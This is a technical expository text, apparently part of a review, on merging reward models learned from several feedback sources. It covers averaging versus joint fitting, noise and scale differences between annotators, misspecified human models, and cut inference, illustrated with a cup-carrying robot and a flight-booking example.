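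The Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features is a logistic regression on the differences between two runs' features. Rosenblatt and Nadler's logistic simulations are therefore the closest to reward learning. They used 50 weights and 10 to 100 machines. With many observations per machine, the average came close to the pooled fit. With small or moderate numbers, it did noticeably worse, and the gap was larger for logistic and other non-linear models than for linear ones.

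*A review of distributed statistical inference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for how finely the data can be split. If N comparisons are split into parts of n each, the squared error of the average is at most about C₁/N + C₂/n², where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The second term is negligible only when n is well above √N, so with a million comparisons, each part needs many more than a thousand.

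They also describe a correction that takes one more round of communication. The machines receive the average, and each returns the slope and curvature of its own log-likelihood at that point, without sharing raw data. The centre adds up the slopes and curvatures and takes one Newton step, which moves the estimate to the peak of the parabola defined by the totals. In the rug example, if 73.1% of all the choices favour the run round the rug, this step moves the estimate from 1.025 to 0.9999.

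### Many parameters per observation

The picture is worse when designers use larger models as they collect more data. Rosenblatt and Nadler analyse this for linear models in which the number of parameters per observation in each part, written κ, stays constant as both numbers grow. For least squares, the squared error of one part's fit is proportional to κ/(1 − κ). Averaging m parts divides this by m. The pooled fit has only κ/m parameters per observation, so the ratio of the two squared errors is

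[(κ/m) / (1 − κ)] ÷ [(κ/m) / (1 − κ/m)] = (1 − κ/m) / (1 − κ)

With 0.2 parameters per observation and ten parts, this is 0.98/0.8, or about 1.23. More data of the same kind would not bring the ratio down to 1 if the number of weights grew in proportion. For a reward with 200 weights and 10,000 ratings, the cost of splitting rises quickly:

| Parts | Ratings per part | Squared error relative to the pooled fit |
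|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.63 |
| 40 | 250 | 4.90 |

This loss arises because each fit uses only its own part's few ratings to estimate how the features vary together, and errors in that estimate make the weights noisier. Least squares is unbiased here, so bias doesn't contribute. Other fitting methods can lose more. If the fit minimises absolute errors and the noise follows a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution, the loss at small κ grows 1.83 times as fast as for least squares. The formulas don't cover logistic regression, but in simulations with κ = 0.2 it also lost considerably more than least squares, and the loss persisted as the samples grew.

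### When averaging gains nothing, and when it wins

Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, construct a problem in which averaging any number of fits does essentially no better than using one machine's data. It has a single unknown, w, and a weak penalty of strength λ provides all the curvature. Each machine ends up solving

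w + e^w = z / (λ√n)

where z is a standard normal number that summarises its data. The true answer solves w + e^w = 0, which gives −0.57. If λ = 1/(10√n), a machine with z = 1 returns 2.07 and a machine with z = −1 returns −10. The exponential holds back the positive errors but not the negative ones, so the average settles near −3.3 however many machines there are. A pooled fit on 10,000 machines' data would typically be within about 0.06 of the truth.

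A known bias correction refits each machine's model on half its data and extrapolates from the two estimates. In this problem, it only moves the average to about −1.8. The example doesn't contradict Rosenblatt and Nadler, because their theorem assumes the loss stays fixed as n grows, whereas here the penalty weakens. It suggests that averaging can be unreliable for weights that the data in each part barely constrain.

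Averaging can also be more accurate than the pooled fit. Rosenblatt and Nadler give the example of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, when the true weights are all zero. A fixed penalty has more influence on a small dataset, so the separate fits shrink further towards zero, the true value.

A simple case has 100 readings of one weight, each with noise variance 1, and a standard normal prior. The pooled estimate is the mean reading times 100/101. If the readings are split into ten parts of ten and each part is fitted separately with the same prior, the average of the ten estimates is the mean reading times 10/11. The average has 16% less expected squared error than the pooled estimate if the true weight is 0, but 67% more if it is 1. The errors are equal when the true weight is about 0.43 or -0.43. A pooled fit with ten times the penalty would give the same estimate as the average.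 The gain therefore comes from the shrinkage, as it did in Huang and Lee's forecasts, and a designer can get it without splitting the data.

### One large source and many small ones

Designers often weight each model by the size of its dataset. Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026), in *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, worked out when this succeeds. In their setting, m workers have n observations each, and a central server has its own observations from the same distribution. If a fit to n observations has a bias proportional to 1/n, the squared error of the weighted average is of order

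1/N + (workers' share of the data)² / n²

The pooled fit achieves a rate of 1/N. The weighted average matches that rate if the number of workers grows no faster than n. If the number of workers grows faster than n, the weighted average matches the rate only if the server's dataset grows at least as fast as m².

Between these cases, the server's own fit can be more accurate than the weighted average. One of the paper's examples fits a straight line through zero to data that follow a cubic curve. Each of 4,096 workers has 64 observations, and the server has as many as all the workers combined. The weighted average has more than six times the squared error of the server's own fit, because the workers' bias, though small, is larger than the server's random error.

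Tepavčević and colleagues found the same reversal with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The workers had 32,768 images in total and the server had 8,192. With 512 workers, the weighted average of linear classifiers was right 80.06% of the time, compared with 83.14% for the server's classifier alone. The result is about rates and averaging in a single round. If the bias shrinks faster than 1/n, the limit on the number of workers is much looser, and if there is no bias, there may be no limit.

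### Feedback sources are not random splits

All these results assume that the parts differ only by chance. Rosenblatt and Nadler leave systematic differences between machines to future work, and *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights* (2026) notes that papers on distributed estimation routinely assume identical sources, while meta-analysis often does not. The cup robot's sources differ by design, because the owner's demonstrations, comparisons and ratings cover different behaviour and have different amounts of noise.

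Because of this, the argument for averaging fails even if every source reflects the same reward. Suppose the comparisons vary mostly in how much of the rug the robot crosses, and the ratings mostly in how far the cup tilts. The comparisons estimate the rug weight with variance 0.01 and the tilt weight with variance 1, and the ratings do the reverse, with all errors independent. A plain average has variance of about 0.25 for each weight, while using the better source for each would give 0.01. Weighting by dataset size can't fix this, because it applies the same number to both of a source's estimates.

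The remedy is to weight each source's estimates w by its precision matrix J, also called an information matrix, as in the speed and tilt example:

merged weights = (J₁ + … + J_M)⁻¹ · (J₁w₁ + … + J_M w_M)

For the rug and tilt weights, this reduces both variances to just under 0.01. Slud, Vonta and Kagan (2018), in *Combining estimators of a common parameter across samples*, extend the formula to studies that can estimate only some of the parameters. Such a study's matrix has zeros for the parameters it can't estimate, so arbitrary starting values for them have no influence.

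In meta-analysis, averaging fitted parameters can be as good as having every patient's record. *The strengths and limitations of meta-analyses based on aggregate data* cites proofs that, for certain linear models, combining the studies' summaries gives essentially the same estimate as least squares on all the records, even when the studies have different covariances. For many other models, Lin and Zeng's large-sample result applies when the studies share the main parameter but no other unknown parameters.

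Slud and colleagues explain why. A study's profile likelihood is its likelihood at each possible value of the main parameter, with its other unknowns set to the values that fit best. If the studies share none of these other unknowns, each study's can be fitted separately, so the logarithm of the joint profile likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the separate ones. Their curvatures add too, and an information matrix measures the curvature at the peak.

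If two studies share another unknown, fitting them separately can lose information, as it did when the owner's mood affected two ratings. Slud and colleagues measure this loss for two equally large samples that share a centre and a degree of skewness, where the second sample has twice the spread. For slight skewness, the first sample's mean is roughly the centre plus 0.8 times the skewness, and the second's is roughly the centre plus 1.6 times the skewness. The two means together determine the centre, though neither does alone. Separate estimates of the centre retain 77% of the information in the joint fit when the skewness parameter is 0.5, 9% when it is 0.1, and none when it is zero. If each sample instead reports its centre and skewness together, with their joint covariance matrix, no information is lost in large samples unless the skewness is zero.

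The studies must also share the main parameter. If two equally informative sources have true rug weights of 1 and 2, the merged weight tends to 1.5, which is wrong for both. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the difference between the sources adds a term to the squared error, and more data can't remove that term. Naive pooling has the same weakness. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026), which models customers' choices in a chain of shops, finds that when the shops differ, a single fit to all of them is stable but biased for each one.

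Real studies are often too small for the large-sample results to apply. Slud and colleagues reanalysed a lung cancer trial with 570 patients, grouped into 18 centres with as few as 17 patients each. Combining separate estimates from each centre suggested that the experimental treatment lengthened survival by 19%, while fitting one model to all the patients gave 31%. Splitting may not explain the whole gap, because the separate fits let every other coefficient vary between centres and the single model did not. When Slud and colleagues let the treatment's effect vary between centres in the single model, the estimate was 34%, with a wider margin of error.

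Across many trials, the two approaches agree better. *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis* found that hazard ratios, which compare the rates of an event such as death, were on average only 3% lower when calculated from published summaries than when calculated from patients' records. In a single meta-analysis, the ratio from summaries could still be about 14% lower or 10% higher. Part of that difference arises because the published summaries covered fewer trials.

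Other methods besides expectation propagation can fit a joint model without gathering the raw data in one place. In simulations of patients from several hospitals, *Distributed inference for heterogeneous mixture models using multi-site data* (2025) compared a plain average with an algorithm that fits one joint model through repeated exchanges of summaries. The average was more biased in every setting and was sensitive to differences between hospitals. The distributed algorithm came very close to the pooled fit. Reward designers could similarly use the Newton step that Gao and colleagues describe. Each source of ratings or comparisons would report the slope and curvature of its own likelihood, and adding these would give the slope and curvature of the joint likelihood. For this to work, the sources must measure the reward on a common scale, or the joint model must include parameters that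 convert between their scales.

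## Reward scales and noise levels that differ between sources

Averaging fitted weights, even with precision matrices, assumes that all the fits use the same units for reward. Models fitted to comparisons often don't, because comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point or the size of its units.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how well a model fits them. With language models, the constant can even differ between prompts, because annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtract 3 from the reward of every answer to another, and it would fit these comparisons equally well. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also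 allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the difference between the prompts' constants.

The scale of the rewards is undetermined because β multiplies the reward difference, so doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same. Designers commonly set β to 1, and the fit then returns the true weights multiplied by the source's real β. An owner who picks the run around the rug 95% of the time gets a fitted reward difference of 3. A more distracted owner with the same preference, who picks it 73% of the time, gets a difference of 1. Averaging the two models therefore gives more influence to the owner who answered more consistently.

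Differences in scale do little harm if both sources cover the same features and reflect the same reward. The two fits are then β₁w and β₂w, and their average is a multiple of w. Giving consistent annotators some extra weight is even justified, since their answers contain more information about the reward. Differences in scale cause problems when the sources cover different features.

### A ratio of 7.5 to 1

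Suppose the owner of the cup robot compares runs in two sessions. Feature a is how many metres of rug a run avoids, with a true weight of 3, and feature b is how level the cup stays, with a true weight of 2. The two runs in each comparison differ by one unit in one feature. In the morning, the owner is alert (β = 1) and every comparison varies a. In the evening, the owner is tired (β = 0.25), and some comparisons vary a while others vary b. Both sessions contain the same large number of comparisons on a.

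| Method | Weight on a | Weight on b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Morning fit | 3 | 0 | none |
| Evening fit | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two fits | 1.875 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Naive pooling | 1.49 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Average weighted by precision | 1.14 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Joint training, one β per session | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

A robot using the average would accept 7.5 units of extra tilt to avoid one metre of rug, while the owner would accept only 1.5. Part of the error comes from the morning fit's zero for b, which is only a starting value. If both sessions had had the same β, that zero alone would have raised the robot's figure to 3. The difference in scale raises it further, to 7.5.

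Naive pooling avoids the false zero but mixes the two noise levels. When one run has one more unit of *a*, the owner prefers it 95.3% of the time in the morning and 67.9% in the evening. The pooled rate is 81.6%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.49 on *a*. The owner compared runs on *b* only when tired, so that weight stays at 0.5. Precision weighting also ignores the false zero, but it averages the morning and evening weights on *a*, 3 and 0.75, as if they estimated the same number.

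Joint training has three quantities to work with:

β₁ · w_a = 3, β₂ · w_a = 0.75, β₂ · w_b = 0.5

The first two describe the same feature, so their ratio gives β₁ = 4β₂. The last two give w_a = 1.5 w_b. The overall unit is still arbitrary, so the table fixes the morning's β at 1.

The evening session alone could have supplied the ratio of 1.5, so the joint fit here only stops the morning session from distorting it. The overlap is more useful if the morning runs also varied in a feature c, such as time saved, with a true weight of 1. The morning session then gives the ratio of a to c, and the evening session gives the ratio of a to b. Combining the two ratios shows that b matters twice as much as c, which neither session could show alone. Averaging the fits gets the order wrong, with a weight of 0.5 on c and 0.25 on b.

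### Sources with no overlap

Suppose instead that the morning runs differ only in a and the evening runs only in b. The data then determine β₁ · w_a = 3 and β₂ · w_b = 0.5, which gives

w_a / w_b = 6 · β₂ / β₁

and contains no information about β₂ / β₁. A designer who assumes equal noise gets 6 to 1. One who thinks that either session could have been up to four times as consistent as the other gets anything from 1.5 to 24. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. Joint training can't recover the missing ratio, but a Bayesian joint fit would at least report the uncertainty, whereas an average returns a single number.

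*ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same gap in language data. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the comparisons provide no basis for ranking a poem against code, though a neural network will still produce scores for both.

The overlap also has to involve something the owner cares about. If w_a were zero, the owner's choices on a would split evenly in both sessions, whatever the two values of β. A small overlap gives only a rough estimate. With 100 comparisons on a in each session, the estimated ratio of the two β values would have a standard error of about a third of its value, so a true ratio of 4 could easily come out as 3 or 5.5.

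### Estimating the noise

Joint models with many noise parameters are practical. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward per item and one β per crowdworker. To fix the units, it centres the rewards and scales them to a standard spread after each round of fitting, then rescales every β to compensate. It also allows a negative β for workers who tend to give the reverse of the right answer.

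On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older, from 4,091 workers, Shejole and colleagues' method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set of judgements about reading difficulty, the figures were 69.59% and 68.04%. The gain on faces may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed unreliable workers. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the pooled model became much less accurate, while their method lost far less accuracy. In simulations with few answers, however, the methods that estimate each worker's reliability lost some accuracy. A designer with three feedback sources has far fewer noise parameters to estimate than one with 4,091 workers.

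Different types of feedback can differ in noise even when they come from the same person. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in grid worlds. They gave a simulated person four known rewards and estimated β, the rationality level, from five pieces of feedback on each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true value.

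Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a robot knows that run A is either better or worse than run B by 2. A is in fact better, but the owner picks B by mistake. The mistake multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong reward by exp(2β), which is about 7 if the robot assumes β = 1 and about 403 if it assumes β = 3. A β that is too low also makes the robot learn more slowly from correct answers, but Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes.

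A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic errors. Fitting β helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid attention only to extreme moments, though a correct model of the bias often did much better. It didn't help when the person was too optimistic about chance events, because the best β then varied a lot from one reward to another, and the value estimated from the known rewards did not carry over.

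The noise level also affects which feedback is worth collecting. With the same β for every type, demonstrations were the most informative when the person was consistent, but comparisons were better when the person was erratic. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of options, many of them uninformative, whereas a robot can choose two runs whose comparison will be useful. In a small study of seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose which type of feedback to request. All these experiments compare noise settings within a single inference, so they don't measure what averaging separate models would lose.

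Calibration with known rewards would also solve the problem of sources with no overlap, because it estimates each β separately. It requires people to pursue an assigned goal as consistently as they pursue their own.

Using one β per source is a simplification, because an owner may study some comparisons closely and answer others out of habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that without further restrictions, comparisons cannot separate the reward from attention and habits, such as a standing preference for concise answers. Giving each prompt its own scale has a similar limit. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a single comparison can't determine a prompt's scale, even when the analyst knows what margin, in reward units, to attach to the comparison.

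### Rescaling finished models

A designer who has only the finished models can try to put their scores on a common scale before averaging. The table shows several ways of doing this for the morning and evening fits, in runs where a and b vary independently and by the same amount.

| Repair before averaging | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Make each fit's weights sum to one | 4.0 |
| Standardise each model's scores | 3.3 |
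| Match the models on runs that differ only in a | 3.0 |
| The same, leaving out the morning's weight on b | 1.5 |

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so that they can be separated from the noise within a single source. But that result requires the comparisons to cover every feature, and the morning comparisons don't. The morning fit becomes (1, 0) and the evening fit becomes (0.6, 0.4), so one unit of feature *a* still has a different value in each.

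Standardising a model's scores means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. *CSPF* (2026) calculates both from a fixed training set, while *DARC* (2026) recalculates them for each prompt from the candidate answers. If two models have learned the same reward from the same features, standardising removes the difference in β exactly. Otherwise it also removes real differences in importance, because a model that measures only something trivial ends up with the same spread as one that measures something vital. Standardising within each prompt also magnifies tiny differences between answers when all of them are almost equally good.

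Standardising rewards before adding them can still be much better than adding raw scores. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined two rewards for an image generator, one for human preference and one for whether the image matched a checklist. In a plain sum, the reward with the larger variance dominates. Standardising each reward first, a method from *GDPO* (2026), improved both measures, whereas training on either reward alone made the other worse. The two rewards measure different goals, so there was no correct weighting to check the result against.

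Ranking discards even more information. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. They judged that scores were not meaningfully comparable across reward models, because the score ranges can be very different, so they ranked the answers to each of 977 prompts and averaged the ranks. This was enough for their purpose and showed that reward models slightly favour such text.

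Merging rewards by averaging ranks ignores how much better one option is than another. Suppose run X has one unit of a and run Y has two units of b, and their true rewards are 3 and 4. The morning model prefers X and the evening model prefers Y, so their average ranks are equal. Now add a run Z with half a unit of a, which is worse than both. The morning model ranks the runs X, Z, Y and the evening model ranks them Y, X, Z. Adding Z therefore breaks the tie in favor of X, even though Y has the higher true reward.

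Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a log-sigmoid transform. They call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the logarithm of that probability is

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the judgements on different properties are independent given the prompt and the answer, the sum of the transformed scores is the log of the probability that the answer is good on every property. Suppose one answer would beat the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another would do so 45% and 99% of the time. The two answers have the same total raw reward, but their chances of being good on both properties are 81% and 45%.

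Subtracting the reference is essential because it removes the prompt's constant. In experiments with helpfulness, the log-sigmoid without a reference hurt performance, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. With both steps, the combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards outperformed the best weighted sum of raw scores. The main judge in that test was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of those rewards' errors.

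The transform does not remove β. An answer that is 2 points better than the reference has an 88% chance of winning with a careful annotator (β = 1) and a 62% chance with an erratic one (β = 0.25). The transform also aims to favor answers that are good on every property. That goal makes sense for helpfulness and harmlessness, but two sources of evidence about a single reward are not two properties that an answer must satisfy.

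Calibrating the models on shared items comes closest to joint training. On runs that differ only in a, the morning model's scores vary four times as much as the evening model's, so the designer multiplies the evening model by 4 and gets (3, 2). A plain average with the morning model's (3, 0) still weights a over b by 3 to 1, unless the designer leaves out the morning model's uninformative weight on b. If the shared runs also varied in b, regressing the morning scores on the evening scores would give a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 4.

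Absolute judgements can supply common units as well. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) fit a mean and a standard deviation to each answer's reward, and prove that two yes-or-no thresholds are enough to determine both. For example, if "acceptable" means a reward of at least 0 and "good" means at least 1, an answer that 84% of judgements call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. This gives two sources common units only if "good" means the same thing in both. In their experiments with real preference data, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so the units depended on those models and judges.

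### Scores across prompts

The constant for each prompt does not affect which answer to that prompt scores highest, but it matters when someone selects answers from many prompts at once, for example to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on four answers to each of 378 prompts. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores and averaged the human ratings of those answers.

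Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the constant added to each prompt's scores, but the constants in the trained networks evidently contained useful information about which prompts had better answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed them by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve separately generated answers. The order within every prompt stayed the same, but the selected answers were worse for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With raw scores, the selections had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Formulas that used the same reference scores to recalibrate the models gave no clear improvement over raw scores.

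A model can learn the constants directly from ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with each prompt's correct average rating as a target, with the averages shuffled between prompts, or with no such target. For the larger of two model sizes, training on correct averages improved the selected answers by 0.11 points compared with shuffled averages and by 0.12 compared with no target. The model without the target was slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), so a benchmark that tests only this ordering would have given a higher score to the model that selected worse answers. A preliminary test of fine-tuning on answers selected with raw or centred scores showed no difference between the resulting language models, so the benefit for later training is still uncertain.

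## When a source is modelled wrongly

A joint fit can estimate how noisy a source is, but only if the rest of its description of that source is right. The main argument against joint inference starts from this dependence:

1. A joint fit multiplies one likelihood per source, and every likelihood depends on the same reward.
2. Each likelihood is a guess about how people produce that kind of feedback, and some of the guesses will be wrong.
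3. A wrong likelihood pulls the shared reward away from the truth, even on points that the other sources had right.
4. More data from the badly modelled source strengthen the pull and narrow the error bars, so the posterior gives no warning.

If all this holds, separate fits are safer, because each error stays inside one model and the designer can see that the models disagree.

The cup robot can go wrong in this way. In the earlier example, one comparison raised the probability that the owner minds the rug from 50% to 64%. Suppose a sofa blocks the route round the rug during the demonstration, so the owner steers across it. The robot assumes that the owner chose freely among three routes, and takes the demonstration as evidence that the owner doesn't mind. The joint probability falls to 36%, and after four more demonstrations in the same room it is below 1%. An equal average of the two separate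 posteriors would then be 32%, which is still too low but higher than the joint result because the average never gives the demonstrations more than half the weight, however many there are.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the robot interprets the person's feedback as the worst possible choice under the true reward, so it moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer who is unsure may be able to err in the safer direction.

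Some likelihoods will almost certainly be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of misspecification. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in one dataset, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of this variation may be ordinary noise, which a noise parameter can absorb, and similar prompts sometimes deserve different scores.

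The argument depends on how much a wrong likelihood distorts the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it also identifies reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Large errors can occur with simulated people. In *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the standard noisy-choice model for every kind of irrational person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, if a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward without seeing a much better one further away, the robot concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

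Separate fits also have a weakness, because the other sources can't correct them. Baur and colleagues found that a model fitted only to comparisons could give high rewards to places the robot merely passed through often, and that combining feedback types reduced such errors.

### Reports of 0 and 10

Suppose two sources measure the same number and report 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying the two normal distributions gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. A value near 5 is extremely unlikely under either source, since it is about fifty of that source's standard deviations from its report. An equal mixture, or linear pool, puts half the probability near 0 and half near 10.

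The product follows correctly from its assumptions. If both error bars were right, these reports could only come from enormous errors, and two equal errors of 5 would be the least improbable explanation. Under these assumptions, a gap of 10 is about 70 standard deviations, so a designer who checks how well the joint model predicted the data will see that something is wrong. The posterior doesn't show the problem, because rescaling the product to sum to one hides how small it was everywhere.

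Averaging the two best guesses also gives 5, so fitting the sources separately doesn't protect against this error if the designer then merges the guesses into one number. The mixture is safer because it keeps both possibilities.

Whether the mixture changes the robot's behaviour depends on what the number stands for. If it is the height in centimetres at which the owner wants a hook, a hook at 5 is useless to an owner who wants it at either 0 or 10. But if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the number is one of the weights, the expected reward of any run depends only on the average weight. The mixture and the product both average 5, so a robot that has to act at once will choose the same run with either. In this case, the mixture helps only if the robot can ask a question, wait, or avoid steps that it can't undo.

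### Cake and toast

Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she almost always eats cake. A model fitted to her words confidently scores toast higher, while one fitted to her choices confidently scores cake higher. She may have said toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in moments of weakness. At least one model is wrong, and Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look for a way to stay uncertain about which.

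They start from two finished rewards, each a weighted sum of features, and build a distribution over rewards. The robot will act on this distribution while it can still learn more, so they want the distribution to have four properties:

- It gives some probability to every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other, in case the errors affect single weights independently.
- It covers the trade-offs between features that lie between those of the two inputs.
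- It mostly leads to the same behaviour as the inputs wherever the inputs lead to the same behaviour.
- It leads to each input's behaviour about equally often.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with behaviour instead of averaging weights. To draw one reward from the distribution, it takes these steps:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
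3. Fit a single reward to all the runs, as if one person had demonstrated them.

The fitted reward reproduces the average features of the simulated runs, so it always leads to a blend of the two inputs' behaviours. Averaging the weights doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one reward counts only speed and the other only quietness. The fastest route scores 1 for speed and 0 for quietness, the quietest scores the reverse, and both keep the cup level. A third route scores 0.7 on each but spills the cup. The third route scores highest under the averaged reward, although the best route under either input keeps the cup level. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example with this structure.

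The worst true return from following any reward in MIRD's distribution provably equals the true return from following the worse of the two inputs. This is the best possible bound of its kind, but picking one of the inputs at random would also satisfy it. The bound doesn't help if both inputs are bad.

"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" tests its methods in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible, and the planner avoids actions that would prevent the robot from earning rewards that are possible under the distribution. In one test, one input valued cake at 3, the other valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. MIRD made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. A variant that mixes the inputs feature by feature kept the flour, because the high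 values for cake and toast might both be mistakes. Either choice can be right, depending on what is assumed about the errors in the inputs. Adding the two rewards led the robot straight to making cake or toast.

When both inputs favoured cake, one with a weight of 1 and the other with about 0.1, every method made cake except the one that used a normal distribution centred on the average. That distribution had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implied a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake. In the last test, one input valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. Summing the inputs always led to toast. MIRD and its variant were the least likely to make toast, but they sometimes did nothing because the fitted reward could include a penalty for dough.

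These results come from a toy problem with known rules. MIRD has to fit a new reward for every draw, which could be too slow to be practical with neural networks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave every method finished rewards, so they did not compare MIRD with joint training on the original feedback.

### A flight for Alice

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest she prefers cheap flights, which gives weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Averaging the two sets gives −5 per dollar and −5 per hour.

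| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her bookings | Score from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

Her words select the shortest flight and her bookings the cheapest, but their average selects the $2, five-hour flight, which neither source ranks first.

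If the assistant has to book immediately and each source is equally likely to be right, this flight is the best choice. It scores 29 points below the ideal flight if her words are right and 5 below if her bookings are right, an average of 17. The $6 flight averages 22 points below the ideal, and the shortest and cheapest flights each average 32 below.

The average is much harder to defend as a belief about Alice. It implies that she values a dollar and an hour equally, which neither source supports. It would be right if her words and her bookings were biased in opposite directions by the same amount, but not if only one of them was wrong. If she wants speed for work trips and low fares for holidays, the average is wrong for both kinds of trip.

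An assistant with only the averaged reward also has no reason to ask Alice, although a clear answer would save 17 points on average. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the distribution to include rewards that would select each of the four flights, so that the assistant checks with her before it books. The compromise also depends on the units. Doubling both weights from her words doesn't change which flight they favour, but it makes the average select the $6 flight.

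### Cutting off a doubtful source

Statisticians who trust one part of a model more than another sometimes let information flow in only one direction. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, compare this approach with full joint inference. Let D₁ be the trusted data, D₂ the doubtful data, and a an unknown that affects only the doubtful source, such as its bias. The joint posterior for the reward is

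p(r | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(r | D₁) · p(D₂ | r)

Cut inference drops the last factor, so the doubtful data cannot influence r. It still uses them to learn about a:

p_cut(r, a | D₁, D₂) = p(r | D₁) · p(a | r, D₂)

In their first example, the true value is 0. The trusted source has 100 readings with an average of 0.06. The doubtful source has 1,000 readings with an average of 1.04, because it has a bias of 1. The joint model includes an unknown bias, but its prior for the bias has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The joint estimate of the true value is about 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the cut estimate is 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The joint model predicted the trusted readings worse than the prior alone did.

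The cut works only if the designer trusts the right source. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) proves, for models that mix several components, that estimates from the trusted components converge to the true values however badly the suspect components are modelled. The proof assumes that the trusted components are modelled correctly.

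A cut also discards evidence about the reward. If the cup robot's designer cuts off the demonstrations in the speed and tilt example, the ratings alone leave both weights at 0.50, which is the wrong sign for tilt. A source with a small bias can still be worth keeping. With 100 trusted and 1,000 doubtful readings, pooling all of them uncorrected gives a lower expected squared error than using the trusted readings alone when the bias is below about 0.1, which is also the standard error of the trusted average.

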